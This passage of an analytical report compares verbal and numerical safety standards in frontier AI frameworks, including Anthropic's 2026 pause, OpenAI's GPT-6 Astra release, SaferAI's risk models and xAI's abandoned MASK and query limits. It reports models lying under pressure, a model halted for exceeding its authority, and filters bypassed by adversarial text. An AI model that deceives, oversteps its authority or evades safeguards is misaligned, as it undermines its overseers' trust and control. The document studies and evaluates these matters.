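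The example assumes that each model adds to the total danger, which a defender of marginal standards would dispute. If every attacker would use the careless developer's model anyway, withholding a second model protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. OpenAI tries to limit its clause to such cases by attaching conditions. The defender's argument is weaker when models have different strengths, because an attacker who gets stuck with one can turn to another.

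It also treats competitors' behaviour as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a company can change how its rivals behave, and he gives this as the reason Anthropic exists. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", recruits and customers reward a company for responsible practices until its rivals copy them. If that works, a developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are poor loses some of its influence over the rival's safeguards. An estimate of marginal risk for a single release would omit that loss of influence.

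The companies already use fixed baselines to define dangerous capabilities. OpenAI compares the help a model gives to a biology novice with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's to a world without generative AI. A competitor's release cannot change these baselines. The companies could use the same baselines to measure the risk that remains after safeguards, but they would then have to take responsibility for some harm that would have happened without them.

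### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's rule for Critical models requires a halt until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is a weak requirement because safeguards can be specified without being implemented.

A company can specify a safeguard by writing it down. OpenAI also requires safeguards to be sufficient during development, but OpenAI determines when a model has crossed the threshold, writes the standard that ends the halt, and judges whether the safeguards meet it. For equally dangerous models, the rule would require no halt if OpenAI finished all of this on the same day, but a three-month halt if it recognised the capability first and needed three months to write the standard.

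OpenAI made its public case in *Path to Astra*, but that case was necessarily limited as proof of sufficiency because the framework had left the Critical standard blank. Readers could learn which protections OpenAI considered adequate, but they had no earlier published standard to compare them with. The protections may have been excellent, but the words "sufficiently minimize" would have been just as compatible with weaker ones, or with a decision to keep the model inside the company.

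Later that month, OpenAI made the opposite decision about a newer model, halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. Its framework sets no numerical limit on unauthorized behaviour, so the public cannot tell how much the two models differed in this respect.

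### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its stock-market listing prospectus to state that it had met the automated R&D threshold in its policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

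Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. METR had just investigated the company for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold "has already been crossed", in a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate alone was slightly below the required doubling. Because the threshold includes expected progress, Anthropic could act before the measurements were conclusive, but its decision also depended on a forecast.

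Just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that some launches had to wait because the safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse.

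No provision of the activated policy clearly required the delays. Anthropic's plan for the automated R&D threshold does not include a delay. The appendix on competitors could have required one if Anthropic had a significant lead or its rivals were meeting the same standard, but Amodei invoked neither condition. He called the measures "voluntary and unilateral" and said no safety or security incident had prompted them.

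The dates are also evidence that the policy did not cause the training delay. As Tech Trenches noted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's original prospectus disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic filed that prospectus on 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

The pause on releases looks more like an if-then commitment in practice, since Anthropic held the models back after finding that its safeguards were too weak for their capabilities. Until February 2026, its policy would have required the pause, but version 3.4 does not.

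Outsiders therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's policy when the pause should end. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. On the day of the listing, Amodei had promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that the company's systems were safe (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Anthropic could justify starting training in January by saying that security has improved, or waiting until summer by saying that it has not improved enough. Tech Trenches objects that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and that Anthropic decides what counts as satisfied.

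Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects to the change in the policy itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, lists the charge that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered Calvin by listing costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. These are evidence of how the company has used its judgement, but Calvin's complaint is that it no longer has to make such decisions.

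### The case for judgement

The events of 2026 also provide the best argument for verbal standards, which is that developers using their judgement can adopt stronger safeguards than a rule written in advance would require. A company that cared only about complying with Anthropic's plan could have released its models with safeguards that matched the first generation of classifiers. Anthropic instead decided that newer models needed better protection.

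A developer that relies on judgement can also respond to dangers that nobody listed. A numerical target set in early 2025 might well have limited the rate of successful jailbreaks, because misuse by customers was the most familiar problem. That rate would not measure whether a model exceeds its authority without an attacker, the behaviour that worried OpenAI's researchers in GPT-6.1 Astra. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is vague enough to cover a route to severe harm that the company discovers the week before a release.

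How reassuring this is depends on whether the judgement holds when restraint hurts the developer's business. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a mild test. Its shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day and the company had released two new models earlier in the month. The delay to Mythos is stronger evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic held that model back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Even so, a strict company may not stay strict if it changes chief executive and runs short of money.

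The phrase "sufficiently reduces risk" lets a developer require more of its safeguards or less. A developer could keep only the freedom to be stricter by promising not to release any model whose rate of successful misuse exceeds a stated limit, and to hold back any model under the limit that seems too dangerous for some other reason.

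## What do risk researchers want instead, and how is a numerical target derived?

Risk researchers want developers to calculate the required level of protection from the amount of risk that society will accept. Campos and colleagues propose a way to do this. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are estimates, and nobody yet knows how accurate they are.

### From a tolerance to a target

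The developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 1 percent yearly chance of a particular harm. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget, which the developer divides among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that wants a stronger coding model could allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks, leaving less for other risks.

The developer then models the path to harm as a series of steps that experts can estimate separately. For example, a criminal group might have to find a vulnerability, get into a company's network and deploy malware there. Campos and colleagues would ask experts which hacking task a model must be able to do before it raises the group's chance of deploying malware in an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Tasks chosen this way could serve as a key risk indicator (KRI), because experts would have linked each score to a change in real-world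 risk.

Next, the developer pairs each KRI threshold with a threshold for a key control indicator (KCI), set at the level of protection that keeps the estimated risk within the tolerance. If the safeguards cannot reach that level, development stops until they can.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Developers can often predict a model's test scores from the computing power they plan to use, so they can start preparing the safeguards it will need.

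Campos and colleagues propose KCIs for containment, deployment and what they call assurance processes. Containment KCIs mostly concern how hard the model is to steal. A developer that cannot measure this on a continuous scale may use a security level instead, if outsiders audit it. Deployment KCIs cover misuse and accidents, and one example is the success rate of jailbreaks. Assurance KCIs are for models so capable that tests can no longer show they are unable to cause serious harm. The developer then needs evidence that the model will not cause such harm, such as the share of its internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. Campos and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no such method yet gave strong guarantees for large language models, so for now they ask developers for a credible plan to develop one.

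They illustrate the pairing with a fictional example based on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model scores 60 percent (the KRI threshold), the developer must maintain security level 3 (the KCI threshold) to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent per year. They do not calculate these figures, and they acknowledge in a footnote that establishing such links "remains challenging" with current methods. The example covers only theft of the model's weights. A criminal could get the same help through an ordinary account, so the developer would also need a deployment KCI at the same Cybench score.

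### A worked example

A simpler case shows the calculation that the Cybench example leaves out. Every input is invented.

| Invented input | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups that attempt the harm each year, once each | 20 |
| Each group's chance of success without the model | 0.02 percent |
| Each group's chance of success with the model's unrestricted help | 2 percent |
| Tolerance: yearly chance of at least one success | 1 percent |

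Suppose that every group uses the model and that the groups succeed or fail independently. If each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰

Without the model, *p* is 0.0002 and the yearly risk is about 0.4 percent. With unrestricted help, *p* is 0.02 and the yearly risk is about 33 percent, far above the tolerance. To find the highest *p* that the tolerance allows, set the yearly risk equal to 1 percent:

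1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.01

*p* = 1 − 0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.000502, or 0.0502 percent

Each group already has a 0.02 percent chance without the model, so the model may add only 0.0302 percentage points. Unrestricted help would add 1.98 points. The share of that help that may get past the safeguards is:

0.0302 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 percent

The safeguards must therefore remove about 98.5 percent of the added success probability. This is the KCI threshold.

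A red team cannot measure "added success probability" directly, so the developer has to convert the threshold into a result the team can measure. If a group gets either all of the model's help or none of it, the threshold allows about 1 group in 65 to get past the safeguards during the year. If each group makes 100 independent attempts, each attempt can have at most about a 1 in 6,500 chance of success.

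#### Why two of the values fix the third

The KRI threshold in this example is the test score at which experts believe a model would give each group a 2 percent chance of success. Let *m* be that chance, *b* the chance without the model, and *s* the share of the added chance that the safeguards remove. After safeguards, each group's chance is:

*p* = *b* + (1 − *s*)(*m* − *b*)

Substituting this into the formula for the yearly risk gives an equation relating the tolerance, the capability (*m*) and the safeguards (*s*). Once the developer has estimated the number of groups and their chance without the model, it can choose any two of these values, and the equation determines the third.

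| The developer fixes (all invented) | The equation gives |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1 percent; model raises a group's chance to 2 percent | Safeguards must remove 98.5 percent of the added chance |
| Model raises a group's chance to 2 percent; safeguards remove 90 percent of the added chance | The developer is accepting a yearly risk of about 4.3 percent |
| Tolerance of 1 percent; safeguards remove 90 percent of the added chance | Unrestricted help may raise a group's chance to at most 0.32 percent |

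Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in the third situation. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer may have to accept the protection it can get and limit the model's capabilities instead.

### The case for numbers

Suppose a company releases the model in the example with safeguards that remove 90 percent of the added chance, and says it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. It has accepted a 4.3 percent yearly chance of the harm, even if nobody there has calculated it. A published tolerance would let the people who might be harmed see the figure and object to it.

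Numbers also make it easier to notice when a company weakens its safeguards. If the company lowered a published target from 98.5 to 95 percent, readers could calculate that the yearly risk had risen from 1 percent to about 2.4 percent. Under a verbal standard, it could weaken the safeguards by the same amount without changing its written policy. Risk can also rise while the safeguards stay the same. If the next model gave each group a 4 percent chance of success, safeguards that still removed 98.5 percent of the added chance would leave a yearly risk of about 1.6 percent. A company with a fixed risk tolerance would then have to improve its safeguards.

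Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that setting a limit in advance ties the risk estimate to a decision, which makes it harder for the company to ignore the estimate or to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

With a numerical target, a developer also knows how much protection it needs before it chooses its safeguards. In the example, the company could combine a filter that stops 90 percent of groups with identity checks that stop 85 percent of the rest, provided that getting past one did not make it easier to get past the other. Another company could reach the same target by giving the model only to customers it had vetted. Such a target avoids the rigidity that Anthropic found in lists of controls, while still specifying the result. As Koessler and colleagues point out, it also rewards companies for inventing cheaper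 or better safeguards. But a regulator must check each company's risk estimates, which takes more expertise than checking whether a required filter is in place.

Koessler and colleagues also want to compare dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. A company that sets its capability thresholds separately for biology and hacking may accept far more risk from one than from the other without realising it. They acknowledge that risk estimates would show this even without a limit.

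Finally, people can discover that a number is wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is hard to disprove. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks and the yearly totals barely change, its builders know they need to review their assumptions.

### Should the number decide?

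Koessler and colleagues, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, support risk thresholds but think they should "inform, but not determine" what a company does, including whether it releases a model. They recommend that a company set a risk threshold, use risk models to find the capabilities and safeguards that would keep it below that threshold, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. The company in the example would work out once that a certain test score calls for 98.5 percent protection. For each new model, it would then check the score instead of estimating the yearly risk again.

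They prefer this because evaluators can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than its risk. AI has caused few serious incidents from which to estimate probabilities, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. In the example, the company might be able to estimate the 2 percent chance of success, but it would have little idea whether 20 groups were trying.

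A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that wanted to release a model could assume that fewer groups would attempt the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. Companies could also ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that nobody could easily manipulate the overall estimate.

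Koessler and colleagues want crossing a risk threshold to have consequences, but not necessarily a ban. The company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. It could even keep a capability threshold that appeared too lax, if the capability had large benefits or the risk estimate seemed unreliable. Campos and colleagues are stricter and would stop development whenever safeguards missed a KCI threshold. The more flexible approach protects a company from acting on a bad estimate, but it gives back much of the discretion that a numerical target was supposed to remove. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improve.

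#### Choosing the tolerance

Someone also has to choose how much risk to tolerate, and other industries have no single standard to copy. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, many industries require further safety measures until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. A regulator could instead weigh costs against benefits, but many of the benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries, are hard to price.

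The limit also depends on which routes to harm and what time period it covers. A limit for a single route should be stricter than one for all routes together, because each route accounts for only part of the total risk. A limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release would exclude harm from a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

Companies must also specify whether the tolerance includes risk that would exist without the model. In the worked example, the yearly risk is already 0.4 percent without AI, so even perfect safeguards could not meet a tolerance of 0.3 percent. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit the increase in risk a model causes. They want companies to express this increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in shark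 attack deaths. They also warn that counting the risk from competitors' expected models as existing risk could lead every company to behave recklessly.

### SaferAI's quantitative risk models

SaferAI has since tried to estimate the link between capability and harm. It ran a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), then developed the method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

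Each model calculates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps, all of which must succeed. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, about 3 percent of attempts succeed.

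The researchers first used incident reports, threat intelligence and other data to estimate the damage without AI, and had a specialist review each model. They also tested one reviewer by falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can catch bad figures, although they tested only one person.

They then used two sets of hacking tasks as KRIs: Cybench and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts how likely each step of an attack was to succeed if a given task was the hardest that the attackers' AI model could do. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The nine gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed their answers and then revised them.

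Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They combined the answers in a simulation that repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in autumn 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for phishing. In the other two, elite espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. However, their ranges were also narrower than in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average, so the fall may be partly an artefact of the method.

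For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimates implied a far larger increase in total risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures partly so that experts can see which estimates they disagree about.

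The choice of key risk indicators (KRIs) is another source of doubt. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the models, SaferAI acknowledges that some experts thought the task they were given had little to do with the attack step they had to estimate. SaferAI plans to add other evidence, such as simulated computer networks and records of real incidents.

The risk models also do not yet produce a KCI threshold. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI model's capabilities, because determined users could still jailbreak even the leading AI models. Murray and colleagues say they could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they leave this factor out. The worked example solves for this probability and arrives at 1.5 percent.

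Even with that factor, a developer would need to know how much of the total risk the nine scenarios represent before it could compare their results with its tolerance for cyberattacks as a whole. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues make this the first step in setting a threshold. The developer would then translate the overall limit into a limit for each scenario, calculate the safeguards needed to stay below it, and measure whether its actual safeguards were good enough.

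In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks. SaferAI's models also use these networks, which map how the probability of one event depends on others. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025), Halstead and Righetti asked experts to estimate the chance that a self-spreading program would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when the experts assumed that a particular AI hacking capability would become widely available. The experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

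## Which frameworks have set numbers, and what became of them?

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has come close to the kind of target that risk researchers want. In August 2025 it published two numerical limits that its models had to meet before release. Six days later it published results for a new model that exceeded one of them, and by the end of June 2026 it had removed both from its framework. Anthropic's first policy also contained numbers, but they governed how the company tested its models. OpenAI's framework has a number in its definition of a dangerous capability, with none for the safeguards that must follow.

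### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

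Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision any developer had adopted for each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Its lowest score among the four parts would have been 39 percent, for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerances, KRIs and KCIs. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, which is needed to derive an effectiveness target. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

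These scores partly measure how far the companies are from SaferAI's own proposal. The criteria come from the paper by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos helped write both papers. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

The researchers read only the frameworks, so a developer with strict unpublished targets got no credit for them. The researchers checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company could therefore score well with a capability threshold set too high to catch anything. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

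Each percentage began as a researcher's judgement on a seven-step scale, so the scores are less exact than they look. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little, and other graders have ranked the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which scores a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The finding that no company had properly defined a tolerance is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria.

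### Anthropic's testing interval and scaling buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy required new evaluations every three months. It also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that the tests gave a warning before a model was scaled up enough to become dangerous. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported problems with both numbers.

Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It said the delay gave its teams time to get better at drawing out what the model could do, which made the results more reliable. The company then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed testing.

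The three-month figure made even a trivial breach obvious. If Anthropic had promised only to test "regularly", there would probably have been no breach to report, and readers could not have seen it double the time it allowed itself. But the figure measured only whether testing was on time, so a hurried test that met the deadline would have complied, even though taking three more days to do the job properly was a breach.

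A more basic problem was that Anthropic had no reliable way to show that it had achieved the sixfold buffer, although the number sounds like a stronger assurance than "a comfortable margin". It found that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

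Both numbers concerned the evidence about a model's capabilities. Anthropic could have met them perfectly without knowing how well its safeguards worked.

### Numerical triggers

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes a numerical trigger of progress at five times the 2024 pace. An outsider might be able to estimate from release dates whether progress had become that fast, but would have no figure to compare the safeguards against.

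A numerical trigger can also be ambiguous. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set its threshold for automated R&D at compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or that researchers became twice as productive. Researchers might double their output without doubling the pace of progress, for example if they were short of computing power. After readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic specified in version 3.1, released five weeks after 3.0, that it meant the pace of progress in capabilities.

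### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. It contained two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment":

- **The query limit.** The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal test on biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- **The honesty limit.** The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether AI models lie under pressure.

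MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful and record its answer. They separately ask what the model believes, then compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

The query limit is an effectiveness target, and none of the three larger developers has published one for misuse. xAI said that it had worked with outside experts to identify critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning an attack to working with animal-infecting pathogens, and that it used filters to block detailed help with them. It did not explain why answering 1 in 20 such queries would be tolerable. If each query had an independent 5 percent chance of being answered, someone who sent 20 would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

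xAI justified its honesty limit by arguing that a tendency to deceive may raise the risk of losing control of a model. It called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and gave no reason for setting the limit at one half.

The framework described the harm that concerned xAI as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It did not state how likely such an event could be before xAI would refuse to release a model. In December, xAI (2025) reissued the policy as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* to comply with a Californian law. The new version adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but left both limits unchanged. A developer that calculates its limits from a tolerance for harm would have to recalculate them when the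 definition of the harm changes.

xAI also applied the same limits to every model, whereas Campos and colleagues would set a looser target for a model that could barely help with a weapon than for one with expert knowledge of virology. However, xAI's August framework allowed for releases whose expected benefits outweighed "the risks identified by a particular benchmark", and gave the example of a hacking model for trusted defenders.

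This helps explain why xAI did poorly in SaferAI's assessment despite publishing two numerical limits. It scored 21 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had no comparable limits. Stelling and colleagues wanted developers to justify each pair of thresholds with risk modelling that shows why the remaining risk stays within the tolerance. xAI had the second-highest score for risk modelling, at 31 percent, but did not connect its scenarios to its limits. It scored 5 percent for risk treatment, the lowest of the twelve.

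xAI had already dropped one set of numbers by then. In a draft dated February 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months, but the final framework took six. Stelling and colleagues note that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and the final version did not. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The draft was meant for models not yet in development, so it may never have applied to Grok 4. Even so, the thresholds disappeared just as they would have started to matter.

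### What xAI reported

Companies publish test results in a model card, a document that accompanies a new model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on the same day as the August framework. xAI published three more by November: *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) appeared in April, while both limits were still in the framework.

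| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty on MASK (limit: under 50 percent) | Restricted biology and chemistry queries (limit: under 5 percent answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43 percent | No figure |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9 percent | No figure |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47 percent with reasoning, 63 percent without | No figure |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49 percent with reasoning, 46 percent without | Filter missed 3 percent (biology) and 0 percent (chemistry); under attack, 20 and 12 percent |
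| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27 percent, on a modified test | "Almost all" direct requests refused |

#### The honesty limit

Grok Code Fast 1 missed the honesty limit by more than 20 percentage points, but xAI released it anyway and did not mention the limit in the model card. The company suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer every query that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", since the model was meant for coding and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant, though it acknowledged that they could.

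*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, posted on LessWrong and AI Lab Watch within weeks of the framework, objects that the limit made no exception for a model's capabilities or intended use. It also questions why the risk of losing control would not apply to a coding model. xAI could have made a better case under a rule that tied safeguards to capabilities. Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability xAI measured, solving 22.5 percent of the Cybench hacking tasks against Grok 4's 43 percent. But xAI would have needed to write that rule before it had the result.

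This episode is good evidence that numerical targets make missed commitments easier to detect. Anyone could compare 71.9 percent with 50 percent and see that xAI had missed its own criterion. If the framework had required an "acceptably low" rate of dishonesty, xAI's explanation about coding would have been enough to show compliance. But xAI released the model anyway, and the framework contained no penalty for missing the target.

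Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first, a mode xAI offered for applications that need quick responses. xAI found that adding a few sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, cut the dishonesty rate from 47 to 21 percent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 percent without. The August framework described such an instruction as a safeguard, and xAI had used one for Grok 4. xAI left the instruction out of Grok 4 Fast's deployed prompt and recommended that developers add it themselves if truthfulness was especially important to them. The limit did not specify which system prompt to test with, although the added sentences lowered the rate with reasoning by 26 percentage points, and the model had passed by only 3 points without them.

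With reasoning, Grok 4.1 passed with a rate of 49 percent. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample of situations in which a model might lie, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the model's true rate could have been slightly above the limit. A developer that wanted to be confident that a model met the criterion would have required a measured rate of about 47 percent or less.

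The fall to 27 percent for Grok 4.20 is harder to interpret because xAI used a "modified version" of MASK and did not describe the changes. xAI credited the improvement to the model, possibly to its better instruction following. It gave no honesty result for the version in which several copies of the model work together, which was also released, because the test interfered with the instructions to each copy. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under another name for the company, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". A limit of one half on one version of a test may be stricter or looser than the same limit on another.

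AI Lab Watch's larger complaint is that xAI measured the wrong thing, because MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment" and a model could pass without being any less likely to cause a disaster. xAI had some reason to care about deception, since people cannot easily supervise a model that lies to them. But its criterion would have accepted a model that lies about half the time under pressure, even though a developer could not trust such a model.

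#### The query limit

xAI published no query-limit result for the first three models in the table. It reported that they refused nearly all harmful requests in a different test, covering many kinds of crime, from fraud to terrorism. A model could do well on that test and still answer technical questions about pathogens from someone who showed no criminal intent.

While preparing the model card for Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that an error had restricted its earlier evaluations to English prompts, although it had described the test as covering six languages. When xAI ran the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent of the harmful requests with reasoning enabled and 5 percent without it. xAI warned that these figures were not directly comparable with the older ones. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, because the prompts were private and outsiders could hardly have found the error themselves.

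Grok 4.1's card was also the first to give figures on restricted biology and chemistry. The filter missed 3 percent of direct biology queries and almost none of the chemistry queries. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry. xAI had not specified whether its limit applied to ordinary queries or to attacks. The filter comfortably met the limit on ordinary queries, but under attack it missed four times the allowed share of biology queries.

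The figures describe only the filter, so they do not show whether Grok 4.1 complied. The limit applied to answers, and the model may have refused some of the queries that the filter missed. xAI did not publish a combined rate for the filter and the model, or state whether these queries came from the benchmark it had built with SecureBio.

In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI wrote that its filter "refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge". The Grok 4.1 card had included the same sentence, along with a table of percentages. The Grok 4.20 card gave no percentages, although xAI still promised an answer rate below 1 in 20 in its framework.

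### xAI's return to a verbal standard

On 30 June 2026, xAI replaced the framework with a version that contains neither limit (xAI, 2026). The company now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". To decide, it will estimate the probability and severity of each harm, add a safety margin, and make "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new version mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them.

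The new promise is firmer in one respect, because the 2026 version makes acceptable risk a precondition of any public release, whereas the August 2025 framework let xAI weigh a model's benefits against a poor test result. The procedure is also closer to the one Campos and colleagues recommend, because it starts from the probability and severity of harm. xAI may well produce numbers internally when it follows this procedure, but it has published no figure that readers could use to check its decision.

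xAI does not explain in the new framework why it dropped the limits. It had good reasons to reconsider them, since critics thought they showed little about safety and xAI had never justified their levels. It could have replaced them with better-chosen limits, or kept them as a minimum while it developed something more meaningful.

xAI has continued to run MASK, the honesty test. It published the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and corrected several of the results five days later, including the one for MASK. Under the previous framework, readers could have checked whether the corrected figure was still below one half.

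## Can an outsider check a numerical target more easily than a verbal one?

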